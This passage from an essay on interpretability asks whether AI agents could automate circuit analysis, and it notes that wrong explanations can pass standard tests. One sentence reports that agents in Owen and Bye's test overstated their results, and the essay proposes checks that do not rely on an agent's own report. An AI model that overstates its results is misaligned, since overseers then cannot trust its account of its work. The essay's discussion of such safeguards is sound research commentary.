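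If we could calculate a model's score under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, we would know how capable the model was across all environments, but we would still have to examine its internals to find out why. Chollet's definition is slightly more informative because it requires an estimate of how much the model knew beforehand. That estimate is extremely difficult to make for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, because almost any test might resemble something in the training text.

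### Could AI systems find the explanation?

Much of interpretability research is slow manual work. Researchers spent a great deal of effort on a one-layer network that only adds two numbers, and an attribution graph for a large model covers a single prompt. AI systems could do this work on a far larger scale. In the neuron studies described earlier, AI agents already ran some of the experiments and wrote the descriptions.

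Current models have strengths that suit the task. An explanation of a circuit should predict the effect of altering it, and a computer can make the alteration and score the prediction. This gives a model doing the research reliable feedback, as in mathematics but unlike in most of Epoch AI's tasks. Human researchers had to work out each strategy for compact proofs of a network's accuracy by hand, and models that are good at proofs might also find better ones.

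However, a high score would not be enough, because wrong explanations can pass the usual tests, as the experiments on XOR and on random networks showed. An agent that searches for high-scoring explanations is likely to find many of these. Since the agents in Owen and Bye's test overstated their results, people would also need safeguards that don't rely on an agent's own report, such as repeating the analysis on randomised networks and testing explanations on inputs the agent has never seen.

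Some obstacles would remain even for a very capable researcher. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise in a network stays small, in which case a better search would not find one. An AI system might instead produce an accurate description with hundreds of thousands of parts. It could use this to predict the network's behaviour, which would meet the demanding standard of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues proposed. But no person could follow the description, so people would be relying on one AI system's account of another.

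If AI doubles the pace at which companies build new models, interpretability research will have to become faster to keep up. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model with the most detailed published attribution graphs, was five months old when the graphs appeared in March 2025, and far more capable models have since replaced it. Older findings can still be useful if the mechanisms persist. For example, researchers using a different tool found that a newer Claude model also chooses a rhyme before writing the line.
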